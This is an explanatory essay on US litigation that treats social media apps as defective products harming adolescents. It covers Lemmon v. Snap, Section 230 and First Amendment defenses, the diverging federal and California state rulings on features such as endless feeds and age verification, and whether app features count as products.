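# Social media platforms as defective products: the adolescent addiction litigation

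## How a design claim against an app works: Lemmon v. Snap

Since 2022, thousands of young people, parents, school districts and state governments in the United States have sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. They allege that the companies designed these apps to keep minors using them compulsively, and that this led to depression, anxiety, eating disorders and self-harm. Two courts in California, one federal and one state, handle most of the suits.

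The plaintiffs object mainly to how the apps are designed. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, summarized their allegations in November 2023 in *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction*. According to the plaintiffs, the feeds are endless and notifications arrive late at night. Instagram may delay telling users about "likes" until several have accumulated, so that users react more strongly. TikTok covers the iPhone's clock. A child whom Facebook rejects for being under thirteen can immediately try again with an earlier birthday. A user who wants to leave must get past about seven buttons and then wait 30 days. The plaintiffs allege that the companies do this because they earn more from advertising the longer people stay.

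Lawyers target an app's design because a federal statute, Section 230, blocks most suits against a platform over what its users post. If a girl develops an eating disorder after months of watching dieting videos, a suit against the platform over the videos would probably fail because other users made them. So lawyers looked for a wrong that the company had committed itself. Early attempts to treat apps as defective products went badly, and *A Product by Any Other Name?* (2024), a law review article, traces failed suits against the dating services Match.com and Grindr. *Lemmon v. Snap*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2021, opened the way for design claims. It concerned a car crash, not addiction.

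### The three kinds of claim

In law, a design defect is a flaw in how a product was planned, present in every copy, that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. For example, a ladder has a design defect if its plans call for rungs too thin to hold an adult.

A buyer who falls from a ladder can sue the manufacturer under strict product liability. She has to prove that the ladder is a product, that its design was defective and that the defect caused her injury. She does not have to prove that anyone at the company was careless, and the company cannot avoid liability by showing that its engineers did their best.

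A negligence claim is about the company's conduct. The buyer must prove that the company owed her a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that she was harmed as a result. Negligence law also covers bad driving and botched surgery, so a general negligence claim does not require a product, which helps anyone suing over software. The parents in *Lemmon* brought a narrower claim, negligent design, in which the plaintiff does point to a product and argues that its foreseeable dangers outweigh its usefulness.

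In a failure-to-warn claim, the buyer says that the company knew or should have known that the rungs might snap and did not tell her. She also has to show that she would have heeded a warning and so avoided the injury. Plaintiffs can bring this claim in strict or negligent form. When Gonzalez Rogers told the plaintiffs in the federal proceeding to pick five of their eighteen claims for early rulings, they chose both forms, along with the strict and negligent forms of the design claim. Their fifth was negligence per se, in which the breach of a statute (here, two federal laws protecting children) replaces other proof of carelessness.

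All of these claims require proof of causation, which in a personal injury case means proof that the design hurt a particular person, not just that it tends to hurt teenagers.

### Section 230 and the Barnes test

In the early 1990s, an online service could increase its legal risk by moderating what its users posted. In 1991 a federal court in New York held that CompuServe, which did not review what appeared on its forums, was more like a bookshop than a publisher and so was not liable for defamation it knew nothing about. Four years later, a New York state court treated Prodigy as the publisher of a user's attacks on a brokerage firm because Prodigy screened its message boards. Two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to remove this penalty for moderating, and Congress passed it in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. Congress also wrote into the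 statute the broader aim of helping the internet grow.

Under Section 230(c)(1), no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider," meaning third-party content. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives the standard example of a review site that carries a defamatory review. The victim can sue the reviewer but not the site. Judges often call this protection immunity, but in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concluded that it is a defense against liability, not a right to stay out of court altogether, as Katz (2026) reported in *Meta, TikTok, Google Must Face 3,000+ Addiction Lawsuits*.

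In the Ninth Circuit, Section 230 bars a claim only if it meets all three parts of a test from *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009). The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, as almost any website or app company does. The claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information at issue must come from somebody else.

*Barnes* shows how the publisher part works. A woman sued Yahoo for leaving up fake profiles of her that a former boyfriend had posted. The court threw out her claim that Yahoo had been careless in failing to remove them, because deciding what to remove is a publisher's job. But it let her argue that Yahoo had broken a promise to take the profiles down, since anyone who makes a promise can owe a duty to keep it. The two claims involved the same profiles and the same harm but different duties.

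### The crash and the dismissal

The facts of *Lemmon* come from the parents' complaint, which the judges had to accept as true at that stage. Around 7 p.m. on May 28, 2017, Jason Davis, 17, was driving down Cranberry Road in Walworth County, Wisconsin, with Landen Brown, 20, beside him and Hunter Morby, 17, in the back. Their car reached 123 miles per hour. Several minutes later it left the road at about 113, hit a tree and burst into flames, and all three died.

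Shortly before the crash, Brown had opened Snapchat and used its Speed Filter, which displayed a user's real speed over a photo or video. Snapchat also gave out "trophies, streaks, and social recognitions" without telling users how to earn them, so many users suspected that a snap taken at 100 miles per hour or more would earn a reward. The parents argued that users could not know whether such a reward existed, and that some would drive fast to find out. They did not allege that it existed.

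They also alleged that Snap, the company that makes Snapchat, had plenty of notice. *Carly Lemmon, et al. v. Snap, Inc* (2020), from the US District Court for the Central District of California, lists what they cited: an online petition, a 2015 collision in Georgia at about 107 miles per hour that gravely injured Wentworth Maynard, a crash near Philadelphia that killed three young women, and another near Tampa that killed five people. Snapchat showed one warning when a user first opened the filter and another when the user passed 15 miles per hour, but the parents called these warnings ineffective.

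Morby's and Brown's parents sued in May 2019 for negligent design. Judge Michael Fitzgerald dismissed their first complaint but let them amend it. In February 2020 he dismissed the amended complaint without letting them amend again, ruling that Section 230 barred it. He relied on Ninth Circuit cases holding that a website does not become the author of its users' material by giving them neutral tools to create it. One of these, *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), had treated a site's recommendations and notifications as neutral tools, and Fitzgerald treated the Speed Filter the same way. He reasoned that the young men sped to capture the speed for a post, so the parents were in effect blaming Snap for failing to police posts.

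### How the Ninth Circuit reasoned

The parents appealed, and in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel reversed the dismissal. Nobody disputed that Snap provides an interactive computer service. Writing for the panel, Judge Kim McLane Wardlaw found that the claim met neither of the other two parts of the *Barnes* test.

Wardlaw decided whether the parents were treating Snap as a publisher by looking at the source of the duty they accused it of breaching. In the Ninth Circuit's cases, publishing means reviewing and editing what other people have written and deciding whether to put it up or take it down. The parents instead accused Snap of breaching a manufacturer's duty to avoid designing a product that exposes people to unreasonable risk. They said the defect lay in how the filter and the reward system worked together. Snap could have met its duty without altering anything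 its users had created, for instance by disabling the filter in a fast-moving car, and Wardlaw took this as confirmation that the claim did not treat Snap as a publisher.

This step is the most open to attack. A snap with a speed printed on it is a user's post, and nobody could have made one without the filter. Snap made a version of this argument, saying that the parents' case depended on users' ability to tell others how fast they were going. Wardlaw answered with *Doe v. Internet Brands*, a 2016 decision that had let a failure-to-warn claim past Section 230. Snap's whole business is publishing, so hardly anything it does would happen without it. If that connection were enough, Section 230 would protect Snap from almost every suit. The test is whether the plaintiff faults the company for publishing, and the parents did not. They had written in their complaint that the post harms nobody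 and that the danger is the speeding.

The same concession helped the parents on third-party content. Snap had designed the filter and the reward system, and the claim did not depend on whether Brown sent a message or what it said. Wardlaw accepted that a company does not become the author of what users make with a neutral tool. She held that this rule protects the company when a plaintiff blames it for what users made, but gives it no general immunity for the tool. Snap also quoted the statement in *Dyroff* that such tools are not content. Wardlaw replied that if the filter was not content, then the parents' claim involved no content and Section 230 did not apply.

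In a footnote, the court said the parents could use Brown's snap as evidence that the filter had influenced the driving. But they could not fault Snap for showing the young men other people's speeding snaps, even if those snaps had encouraged them to speed, because that would make Snap liable as a publisher of third-party content.

### What the ruling left open

The appeals court did not find Snap negligent. It also did not decide whether the filter caused the crash, or even whether the parents had adequately alleged that it did. District Judge Fitzgerald had not yet ruled on causation in the amended complaint or decided whether Wisconsin or California law governed it. The panel also took for granted that Snapchat is a product.

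The largest gap concerns features that do harm only through content. In *Lemmon* the danger arose in the car, before anybody posted anything. An endless feed is harder to classify, because scrolling through an empty app would hurt nobody and a child is harmed only while looking at things other people made. Yet her complaint may be about lost sleep and lost hours rather than any particular video. The opinion leaves open whether such a claim concerns the app's design or its content.

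Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University who follows Section 230 cases closely, discussed two readings of the decision in his blog post *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*. He wrote that it might mean Section 230 never applies once a plaintiff alleges a defective design. He thought it more likely that Section 230 still applies whenever the alleged defect causes harm by producing third-party content, and he expected that to cover most lawsuits. Under this narrower reading, a man whose harasser used fake Grindr profiles to send strangers after him would still lose, because the profiles caused the harm. Goldman nonetheless disliked the ruling. He thought the court had ignored the fact that the filter existed only to make content, and that the ruling's wording would invite bad suits. It is unclear, for example, whether somebody hurt while filming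 a stunt could sue TikTok for rewarding stunts with views, even if he never posted the video.

The EFF, which usually defends Section 230, welcomed the decision. On its reading, which is close to Goldman's narrow one, a company can lose protection when its own conduct causes the harm, but keeps it when the harm comes from other users' speech. That protection still applies when plaintiffs add a complaint about design, as they had in cases about harassment or illegal drug sales. Because the court kept this distinction, the EFF saw no new incentive for platforms to censor users.

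The footnote about other people's snaps makes the broad reading hard to defend, but the narrow reading may protect the companies less than Goldman supposed. Plaintiffs choose what to complain about, and the parents got past Section 230 partly by saying they were not suing over the post. Later plaintiffs could draft their complaints the same way, but they would then have to prove that the design hurt them independently of the content they saw.

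Goldman also predicted that the parents would probably lose once the case went back to Fitzgerald. A Georgia appeals court had already held, in Maynard's own suit over the 2015 collision, that Snap owed him no duty. But Georgia's Supreme Court reversed that holding, and on March 31, 2022, Fitzgerald refused to dismiss the *Lemmon* complaint. He found that the parents had adequately alleged duty and causation, as Goldman recounted in his blog post *Does Snapchat's Speed Filter Cause Car Accidents?* Fitzgerald thought that even without trophies, the filter had no realistic purpose except to get users to travel fast and record it. Snap had suggested that people might use it while jogging or on a Ferris wheel, which Fitzgerald called highly implausible.

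Snap had removed the filter by then. SiliconANGLE's *Facing ongoing lawsuits, Snap says it's removing its controversial speed filter* (2021) reported the company's decision six weeks after the appeals court ruled. The March 2022 order meant only that the parents' account was plausible enough for the case to proceed. Law360's case page, *Carly Lemmon et al v. Snap, Inc*, lists no coverage after its report on that order and gives no final outcome, so the influence of the appeals court's ruling rests on its holding about Section 230, not on any finding against Snap.

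Other plaintiffs soon tried the same approach. Bloomberg Law's *Tech's Online Content Shield Dented by Product Liability Claims* (July 2022) described product liability as a new strategy that was bringing them some success. However, federal judges had just reached opposite conclusions in suits against Snap and the video-chat site Omegle.

### The federal and state proceedings

Many addiction suits were being filed by then, and in October 2022 they were grouped into two proceedings, one federal and one state. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, gives the filing dates as October 6 for the federal proceeding, MDL 3047, and October 24 for the state one, JCCP 5255.

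"MDL" stands for multidistrict litigation. A panel of federal judges sends similar suits from around the country to one judge, who manages the exchange of evidence and rules on the legal questions the suits share. Each suit remains separate, and each plaintiff must prove their own injuries. Gonzalez Rogers oversees the federal cases in Oakland. Judge Carolyn Kuhl oversees the state cases in Los Angeles, under a similar California procedure called a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding. The main defendants in both are Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), Google (which owns YouTube), Snap, and TikTok with its parent company, ByteDance.

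The federal docket has grown quickly. In November 2023, Gonzalez Rogers counted hundreds of individual cases, more than 140 school district suits and actions by over thirty state attorneys general. *Federal Multidistrict Litigation and Social Media Addiction* (Calvert, 2025) put the total above 2,000 as of October 1, 2025. Novak Jones (2026) reported in *US court gives green light to 3,000 lawsuits* that, according to Katz, the total had passed 3,000 by August 2026. The plaintiffs included states, municipalities, school districts and individuals.

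The available figure for the state proceeding is vaguer. *The Jere Beasley Report* (Beasley, 2026) puts it at "thousands" of cases. The newsletter is published by a law firm, one of whose lawyers helps lead the plaintiffs' side in that proceeding. It also reports that in August 2026 Meta and 51 state and territorial attorneys general asked Gonzalez Rogers to approve a settlement of the states' claims, which would leave the claims of families and school districts in place. Kuhl's court held the first trial of an individual case, which ended in 2026 with a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google.

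*Lemmon* binds Gonzalez Rogers, whose court is in the Ninth Circuit, but not Kuhl, because California courts treat a federal appeals court's reading of a federal statute as persuasive rather than binding. *Lemmon* interprets only Section 230, so both judges had to rely on other law, mostly state law, to decide whether an app or one of its features is a product.

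## Which features Section 230 and the First Amendment protect

The companies asked both judges to throw out the litigation, arguing that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred every claim. Both refused in autumn 2023, but they disagreed about whether some of the most important features, including the endless feed, were protected.

A design claim has to overcome both Section 230 and the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution. Section 230 concerns third-party content, while the First Amendment also protects a company's own speech, and defendants can raise it against a suit for damages.

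### The federal test

In her November 14, 2023 order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Gonzalez Rogers criticized both sides for taking an "all or nothing" approach and ruled on each alleged defect separately. Drawing on *Lemmon* and *Internet Brands*, she asked whether the company could fix the defect without changing what third-party content it publishes. If it could, Section 230 does not bar the claim.

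Some features were easy to decide on. For example, Meta could make accounts easier to delete without changing anyone's posts. Age verification was harder because a federal appeals court had held in 2008 that Section 230 protected MySpace from a claim that it should have checked users' ages. Gonzalez Rogers noted that the plaintiffs in that case wanted MySpace to use the information to keep children off the platform. The plaintiffs before her had suggested that another use was to tell a 12-year-old user's parents, who could then limit her access or talk to her about what she might see.

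Gonzalez Rogers followed *Lemmon* on filters that alter a user's appearance. The plaintiffs alleged that children are harmed by making and seeing altered pictures of themselves, even if they never post them. In their First Amendment defense, the companies cited a decision that protected a magazine's digitally altered film stills. The judge answered that the decision protected the pictures, not the software that altered them.

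The companies also suggested that making child sexual abuse material easier to report would force them to remove more of it. She replied that they could instead pass the reports to a government agency or issue warnings.

An endless feed failed the test because fixing it would require a company to give the feed an end, which Gonzalez Rogers counted as publishing less. She treated locking minors out at night or during school hours the same way. An optional timer also reduces the number of posts users see, but she distinguished it because users choose whether to switch it on and the company remains free to publish.

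The table gives her rulings on the design claims. She did not consider the First Amendment for features that Section 230 already protected.

| Alleged defect | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak age verification | Allowed | Allowed |
| Weak parental controls and no notice to parents | Allowed | Allowed |
| No opt-in time limits | Allowed | Allowed |
| Obstacles to deleting an account | Allowed | Allowed |
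| Appearance filters | Allowed | Allowed |
| No labels on filtered images | Allowed | Allowed |
| Poor tools for reporting abuse material and predators | Allowed | Allowed |
| Timing of notifications about the company's own content | Allowed | Barred |
| Timing of notifications about third-party content | Barred | Not reached |
| Endless feeds and autoplay | Barred | Not reached |
| No default time limits | Barred, but see below | Not reached |
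| No blocks at certain times of day | Barred | Not reached |
| Recommendation algorithms | Barred | Not reached |
| Suggesting minors' accounts to adult strangers | Barred | Not reached |
| Publishing minors' locations | Barred | Not reached |
| Short or disappearing content | Barred | Not reached |
| Private messaging | Barred | Not reached |

Default time limits fall between an optional timer and a lockout, since the company sets them but a user may be able to turn them off. Gonzalez Rogers listed their absence among the defect claims that Section 230 bars, but nine pages later she listed it among those that survived.

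A better-argued motion could also reopen some of the "allowed" rulings, because the companies did not directly argue that Section 230 covers parental controls or that the First Amendment protects them from having to label filtered images.

### Notifications, algorithms and warnings

The First Amendment can protect notifications that Section 230 does not. Suppose Snapchat sends a boy a notification late at night saying he has won an award. Snap created that message, so Section 230 does not cover it. But the message is also Snap's speech, and the plaintiffs objected to when and how often Snap sent such messages. Gonzalez Rogers saw no way to fix that without changing when and how much Snap speaks, so she held that the First Amendment barred the claim.

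If Instagram tells the boy that a classmate has "liked" his photo, Section 230 bars a claim about the timing of the notification because the "like" came from another user. The judge relied on *Dyroff*, where the Ninth Circuit had protected a website that notified a user of new posts in a group where he went on to buy drugs. A design claim about the timing of notifications therefore fails in the federal proceeding whether the company or another user created the content.

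The plaintiffs' most ambitious argument was about recommendation algorithms. They said that TikTok's algorithm relies heavily on how long users spend on each video, and that it picks what will keep them watching longest, not what interests them most. In their view, an algorithm built to hold attention is not doing a publisher's work of selecting information.

Gonzalez Rogers answered that Section 230 does not depend on a publisher's motive. If it did, any website that made money by keeping its users interested would lose protection. Deciding what to show, when and to whom is an editorial function, whether an editor or an algorithm does it. The plaintiffs had also proposed no way to fix the algorithms without changing those decisions. She said her answer would be different if the companies had materially altered the posts, because they would then have helped create them.

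Gonzalez Rogers allowed failure-to-warn claims about all the alleged defects, including features she had removed from the design claims. A company can warn that its endless feed may be addictive without changing the feed. She held that the duty to warn came from what the companies knew about harm to children, through public studies and their own research, and not from what they published.

The plaintiffs won this point partly because the companies had not briefed Section 230 on the warning claims and had raised the First Amendment only in their reply. According to the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the judge expressed "skepticism" in a later ruling about the plaintiffs' "novel" warning theories and let them proceed only "for now."

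The negligence per se claim also survived both defenses. It rests on duties to report abuse material and to get parents' consent before collecting children's data, and neither duty depends on whether a platform is a publisher.

### How Judge Kuhl reached a different result

Kuhl had ruled a month earlier, on October 13, 2023, and she took the questions in a different order. She first asked which of their thirteen legal claims the plaintiffs in the state proceeding had properly stated. She rejected the product liability claims because she did not consider the platforms products. The two claims that remained were general negligence against all the companies and fraudulent concealment against Meta.

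She then asked whether the negligence claim, at its core, blamed the companies for what users had posted or for something the companies had done. She read the complaint as alleging that the companies had built features that addict minors regardless of what they watch. Her examples included continuous scrolling, autoplay and late-night notifications. Gonzalez Rogers soon excluded all three from the federal design claims, but the jury in Los Angeles later heard evidence about infinite scroll.

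The two rulings differed partly because of procedure. In the California case, the companies had filed a demurrer, a motion that tests whether a complaint states a valid claim if its allegations are true. Gonzalez Rogers granted the federal equivalent, a motion to dismiss, for some defects and denied it for others. A California court cannot use a demurrer to remove part of a cause of action, so if some of the alleged facts support the claim, all of it goes forward.

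Kuhl accepted that parts of the complaint could be read as attacks on third-party content, such as the allegation that "thinspiration" posts lower girls' self-esteem. The companies suggested at the hearing that she could cut those parts, but they cited no authority showing that Section 230 overrides California procedure. The whole negligence claim therefore proceeded, although she had not approved every allegation in it.

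Kuhl also gave the companies less protection under the First Amendment. She borrowed a comparison from an earlier case, which distinguished the poems in a book of Shakespeare's sonnets, which are expression, from the paper and print, which are a physical object. She wrote that the design features are more like the physical book than the poems. The companies instead compared endless scroll to an editor's arrangement of a collection. Kuhl replied that they had cited no case in which the harm came from how a publisher presented the material rather than from the material itself.

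She acknowledged that holding the companies liable might lead them to deliver less content. But the Supreme Court had let householders stop a sender from mailing them sexual material, and she reasoned that the companies likewise had no right to send children content that the children could not avoid. That comparison depends on proof of addiction, because teenagers open the apps themselves, while the householders had asked the sender to stop.

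In July 2024 Kuhl came closer to a feature-by-feature analysis when she ruled on the companies' motion to strike, which can remove individual allegations from a complaint. The companies mainly targeted claims about sexual predators, abuse material and dangerous "challenge" videos, which the sample complaints in the 2023 ruling had not raised. Her decision, *Social Media Cases* (Los Angeles County Superior Court, 2024), departs from the federal order on four features.

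She allowed claims about two features that Gonzalez Rogers had held barred:

- **Location tags.** Gonzalez Rogers had relied on two appeals court decisions that the plaintiffs did not answer. Kuhl pointed out that the location information in those cases came from third parties. Here the companies generate it by tracking a minor's phone, much as Snap generated the speed in *Lemmon*.
- **Friend suggestions.** For Gonzalez Rogers, a profile is third-party content, so recommending one is publishing. Kuhl focused on what the company adds. When Facebook presents a stranger as someone a child "may know," it speaks for itself, and the plaintiffs alleged that this makes a fake profile more dangerous.

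On the other two features, she sided with the companies:

- **Age verification.** A California appeals court had rejected such a claim against MySpace in 2009, and Kuhl followed that decision.
- **Reporting tools.** Kuhl agreed that receiving a report does not oblige a company to remove anything. But she thought that companies use reports to decide what to remove, and that Section 230 protects those decisions.

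The judges agreed that Section 230 protects private and disappearing messages. They also agreed that it protects video recommendations, though Kuhl did so reluctantly. A 2024 California appeals decision, *Wozniak v. YouTube*, bound her, but she called the opposing reasoning of several federal judges persuasive.

She did allow claims about features that let strangers send minors money or virtual gifts. She also left many of the barred features in the complaint as background. For example, a company cannot be held liable for offering disappearing messages, but the feature may help show that the company was careless in introducing a child to adult strangers.

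### Can design be separated from content?

Goldman, the law professor who had criticized *Lemmon*, disagreed with both 2023 rulings but published a detailed critique only of Kuhl's. In *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*, he argued that the distinction she tried to draw does not exist. Endless scroll displays third-party content, and a Snapchat "streak" counts how long two users have kept messaging each other, so it depends on their messages. He wrote that if teenagers are addicted to anything, it is to engaging with their peers.

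He did not think it mattered that no particular video had caused the harm, because Section 230 applies to third-party content in general. He accused Kuhl of inventing a requirement that a claim concern a specific item. He also distinguished *Lemmon* because it involved a tool for making content, whereas most of the features in the addiction suits are for consuming it. On the First Amendment, he similarly argued that choosing how to present material is an editorial decision even if the publisher presents everything the same way, and that the threat of huge damages would discourage such decisions.

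Gonzalez Rogers already conceded much of this when she held that Section 230 protects feeds, autoplay and recommendations. The objection is weaker against the claims she let proceed, which concern other features. For example, a child's complaint that she cannot easily delete her account does not depend on anything in her feed. Goldman could reply that parents want age checks only because of what their children might see. But under *Internet Brands* and *Lemmon*, that kind of link to content is not enough to bar a claim.

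Kuhl relied on the same principle. She added that a jury might well find that the content had addicted the plaintiffs, but that at this stage she had to accept their allegation that the design had done it. Goldman thought this confused two questions, and he has a point about the endless feed. A jury can decide what kept a teenager scrolling, but the court must decide, as a question of law, whether a duty to end the feed would regulate publishing.

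The judges disagree about what publishing includes. Kuhl wrote that the plaintiffs were not asking the companies to publish or remove anything. A feed could stop at midnight, for example, and every post could remain available. In Gonzalez Rogers's view, a company that has to stop its feed is publishing less, even if it deletes nothing. Her view fits more easily with *Dyroff*, which protected more than the posts themselves, while Kuhl's is closer to the emphasis in *Lemmon* on leaving users' posts unaltered.

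Kuhl does treat a claim as one about content when the plaintiff blames a specific video. In June 2024 she dismissed the school districts' suits in the state proceeding, mostly because the law of negligence and nuisance did not cover their losses. One Florida district had also blamed TikTok challenge videos for a broken sink. She held that Section 230 barred that claim because the students had allegedly copied what they saw. Goldman asked whether this was consistent with her 2023 ruling. It is if one accepts her distinction between a feature that harms users whatever they watch and a video that leads them to do harm.

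### What appeals courts have decided

The Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals in the litigation without deciding which features are protected. Gonzalez Rogers had refused Meta permission to appeal her November 2023 order. She later let most of the claims by states and school districts proceed but found that Section 230 significantly limited them. Meta appealed that ruling without asking permission, and TikTok joined. The plaintiffs filed their own appeals over the features she had excluded.

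On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed all of these appeals because it did not yet have the power to hear them. A party can normally appeal only after a final judgment. One exception covers rulings that a court could not effectively correct later, such as a refusal to recognize a right not to be sued, since a trial would destroy that right. Meta argued that Section 230 gives it such a right because the statute says that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law.

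Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the panel, read those words to mean only that Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws. She observed that Congress says so clearly when it wants to grant immunity from suit. Section 230 has no such clear statement, so Meta has to wait until after a judgment to raise its defense on appeal. She gave two further reasons for waiting. Gonzalez Rogers had said that she might revisit the issue, and a court cannot apply Section 230 without examining what the plaintiffs accuse the company of doing, which is also what the case is about.

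The decision therefore leaves both judges' views of the endless feed in place. But the companies may have to spend time and money on a trial before an appeals court considers a defense that could have ended the case. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), from a group that had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, called the ruling a blow to the companies even though the court did not rule on the merits.

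Massachusetts's highest court reached the merits on April 10, 2026, and unanimously allowed the state's attorney general to sue Meta for allegedly designing Instagram to addict children. According to CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts court rules* (2026), no state high court had previously considered whether Section 230 bars such claims. The court let Meta appeal early, then held that the alleged harm came from the platform's design and not from the information it published, as Mealey's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reported. The state's complaint covers endless scrolling and constant notifications, so the decision supports Kuhl's reading over Gonzalez Rogers's on those features.

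The Massachusetts decision does not bind either of them, and it concerned consumer protection and public nuisance claims, not product liability. Goldman, in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, wrote that the decision severely limits, and may eliminate, Section 230 in Massachusetts. He noted that the court had agreed to review only the Section 230 issue, so the ruling does not settle whether the First Amendment protects the same features.

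The Ninth Circuit considered the First Amendment when NetChoice, a technology trade group, challenged a California law that restricts addictive feeds for minors. Particle's *Ninth Circuit Largely Upholds California Law Curbing 'Addictive' Social Media Feeds* reported that a panel rejected most of NetChoice's objections. The panel blocked only a rule that platforms hide "like" and share counts from minors by default, because that rule targeted particular content and the state had less restrictive options. The case concerned a statute, not a claim for damages, and further proceedings were still to come. But the ruling suggests that the First Amendment may not fully protect the companies' feeds if they lose Section 230 protection.

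## Whether a social media feature is a product

A design claim that Section 230 and the First Amendment do not bar can still fail under state law. Strict product liability and negligent design both require a product, and judges developed those rules for things like cars, power tools and soda bottles. In autumn 2023, Gonzalez Rogers held that the features still at issue in the federal proceeding were products or parts of products, while Kuhl held that the platforms were not products.

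### The definition

Both judges started from section 19 of the Third Restatement of Torts, published in 1998. A Restatement is a summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It becomes law in a state only if the courts there adopt it. Section 19 defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption." Other things qualify if their distribution and use are similar enough. Services do not qualify, even when a business sells them.

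Electricity is the standard example of an intangible product. Most courts treat it as a product once it has passed through the customer's meter. Some have also applied product liability to navigational charts that contain false information, since a ship's captain in poor visibility may have no other way to know how deep the water is.

Product liability law does not treat ideas as products. The leading case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which mushroom enthusiasts fell severely ill after relying on a reference book to identify safe wild mushrooms. They sued the publisher under strict liability and lost. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the printed book might be a product but the information in it was not, and drew the comparison to Shakespeare's sonnets that Kuhl later borrowed. Another appeals court applied the same rule in 2002 to violent video games, films and websites that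 had allegedly led a 14-year-old to shoot his schoolmates.

The result can depend on which state's law applies. The plaintiffs in the federal proceeding chose New York law for their strict liability claims and Georgia law for their negligent design claims. Neither state defines "product," so Gonzalez Rogers used the Restatement. Ohio limits product liability to tangible things, so she dismissed the Ohio product claims. Both sides agreed that Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia do not allow strict product liability claims.

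### Why Gonzalez Rogers did not classify whole platforms

The companies argued that their platforms are communication services, while the plaintiffs argued that they are products and pointed out that the companies call them that too. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers rejected both positions as too simple. She found that earlier courts had classified various apps as services with little or no reasoning. The companies' own use of the word "product" did not persuade her either, since hiring "product managers" does not make a platform a product.

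The plaintiffs argued that the apps are tangible because they vibrate, make sounds and prompt users to swipe. The judge answered that it is the phone that vibrates. The plaintiffs also compared downloading an app to buying a container at the Container Store, but she did not see what the comparison showed. She also did not think that being in an app store makes an app like goods on a shelf, because people can also reach these platforms through a website or find them already installed on a television.

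The plaintiffs' last general argument concerned software. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that states have adopted, treats mass-marketed software as "goods," and the Restatement suggests that courts might look to the Code for guidance. But the plaintiffs relied on three contract cases from the 1980s. One involved custom software, which counts as a service, and the judge read the other two as covering packages that typically included hardware. She thought a workable analogy might exist, but the plaintiffs had not found it.

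The companies argued that every claim was really about content and so failed under *Winter*. They cited a case that Gonzalez Rogers herself had dismissed in 2022. In that case, a girl had killed herself after Netflix recommended a series involving suicide, and the judge had concluded that without the series there would be no claim. She distinguished the social media cases because the plaintiffs blamed the design of the platforms, not a particular show.

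Gonzalez Rogers found the closest precedent in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida case about a ride-hailing app. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who alleged that the app was defective because it trained drivers to check it constantly, even while driving. The court held that the app was a product, and that Lyft had designed and distributed it as well as using it to provide a service. The companies objected that a car had caused the injury in *Brookes*, but Gonzalez Rogers saw no sign that the court had relied on that fact. She described the Florida court as an intermediate appellate court, but it was a trial court, so the decision carries less weight than she suggested.

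*Lemmon* helped the plaintiffs less directly. The Ninth Circuit had assumed without discussion that Snapchat was a product, "perhaps because they found it obvious," as Gonzalez Rogers put it. She took the case as an example of a product claim that can succeed against a social media company. Kuhl answered the same argument by pointing out that nobody had raised the issue in the *Lemmon* appeal, and that a decision is not a precedent on a point the court did not decide. Kuhl's answer is more persuasive, since an appeals court can assume a point simply because neither side disputes it.

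### The test for each feature

Gonzalez Rogers declined to classify the platforms and turned to the features that Section 230 and the First Amendment did not protect. She asked whether each feature has a tangible counterpart, and whether the alleged defect is independent of the content users see. She said one of these questions might be enough for some features.

Age verification and parental controls passed both tests. They have counterparts in physical products, such as childproof locks on medicine bottles and channel blocking on televisions. The alleged defects concern how children get into an app and whether their parents can supervise them, not what they see there. The judge added that public policy also supported treating these features as products. The notes to the Restatement mention the public interest in health and the justice of placing a loss on the manufacturer that created the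 risk and profited from it.

Limits on session length resemble timers, alarms and the screen-time settings on a phone. The complaint is that children use the apps for long, uninterrupted periods, whatever they are watching.

**Account deletion** has nothing to do with ideas or expression, and Gonzalez Rogers said that the companies' attempt to treat it as a content issue "strains credulity." She gave more weight to the possibility that it is a service, like closing a bank account. But users delete their accounts without an employee's help, which was enough at this stage to make the process a product.

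The judge treated appearance filters as products partly because the companies, in their First Amendment argument, had called them "tools" that people use to modify their own expression. She took this as a concession that the tool is different from the picture a user makes with it. She also let claims about Snapchat's Speed Filter proceed, although Snap said the filter had been defunct for years.

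The claim about labels on filtered images was harder to decide, because a label conveys information about a particular picture. The judge allowed the claim as far as it concerned the tool's design, reasoning that a label helps a viewer interpret a photo without changing it.

Tools for reporting abuse also qualified as products. The plaintiffs objected that people had to log in before they could report child sexual abuse material. The judge called this a matter of user interface and system architecture, but warned the plaintiffs that they could not use the claim to challenge the companies' decisions about what to remove.

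Her reasoning is strongest for parental controls and timers. Section 19 covers intangible things only if they resemble tangible ones, but she named no physical counterpart for the other features. Even the medicine-bottle comparison shows a similar purpose more than similar distribution, and she had already rejected the plaintiffs' attempts to show that people acquire apps the way they acquire goods.

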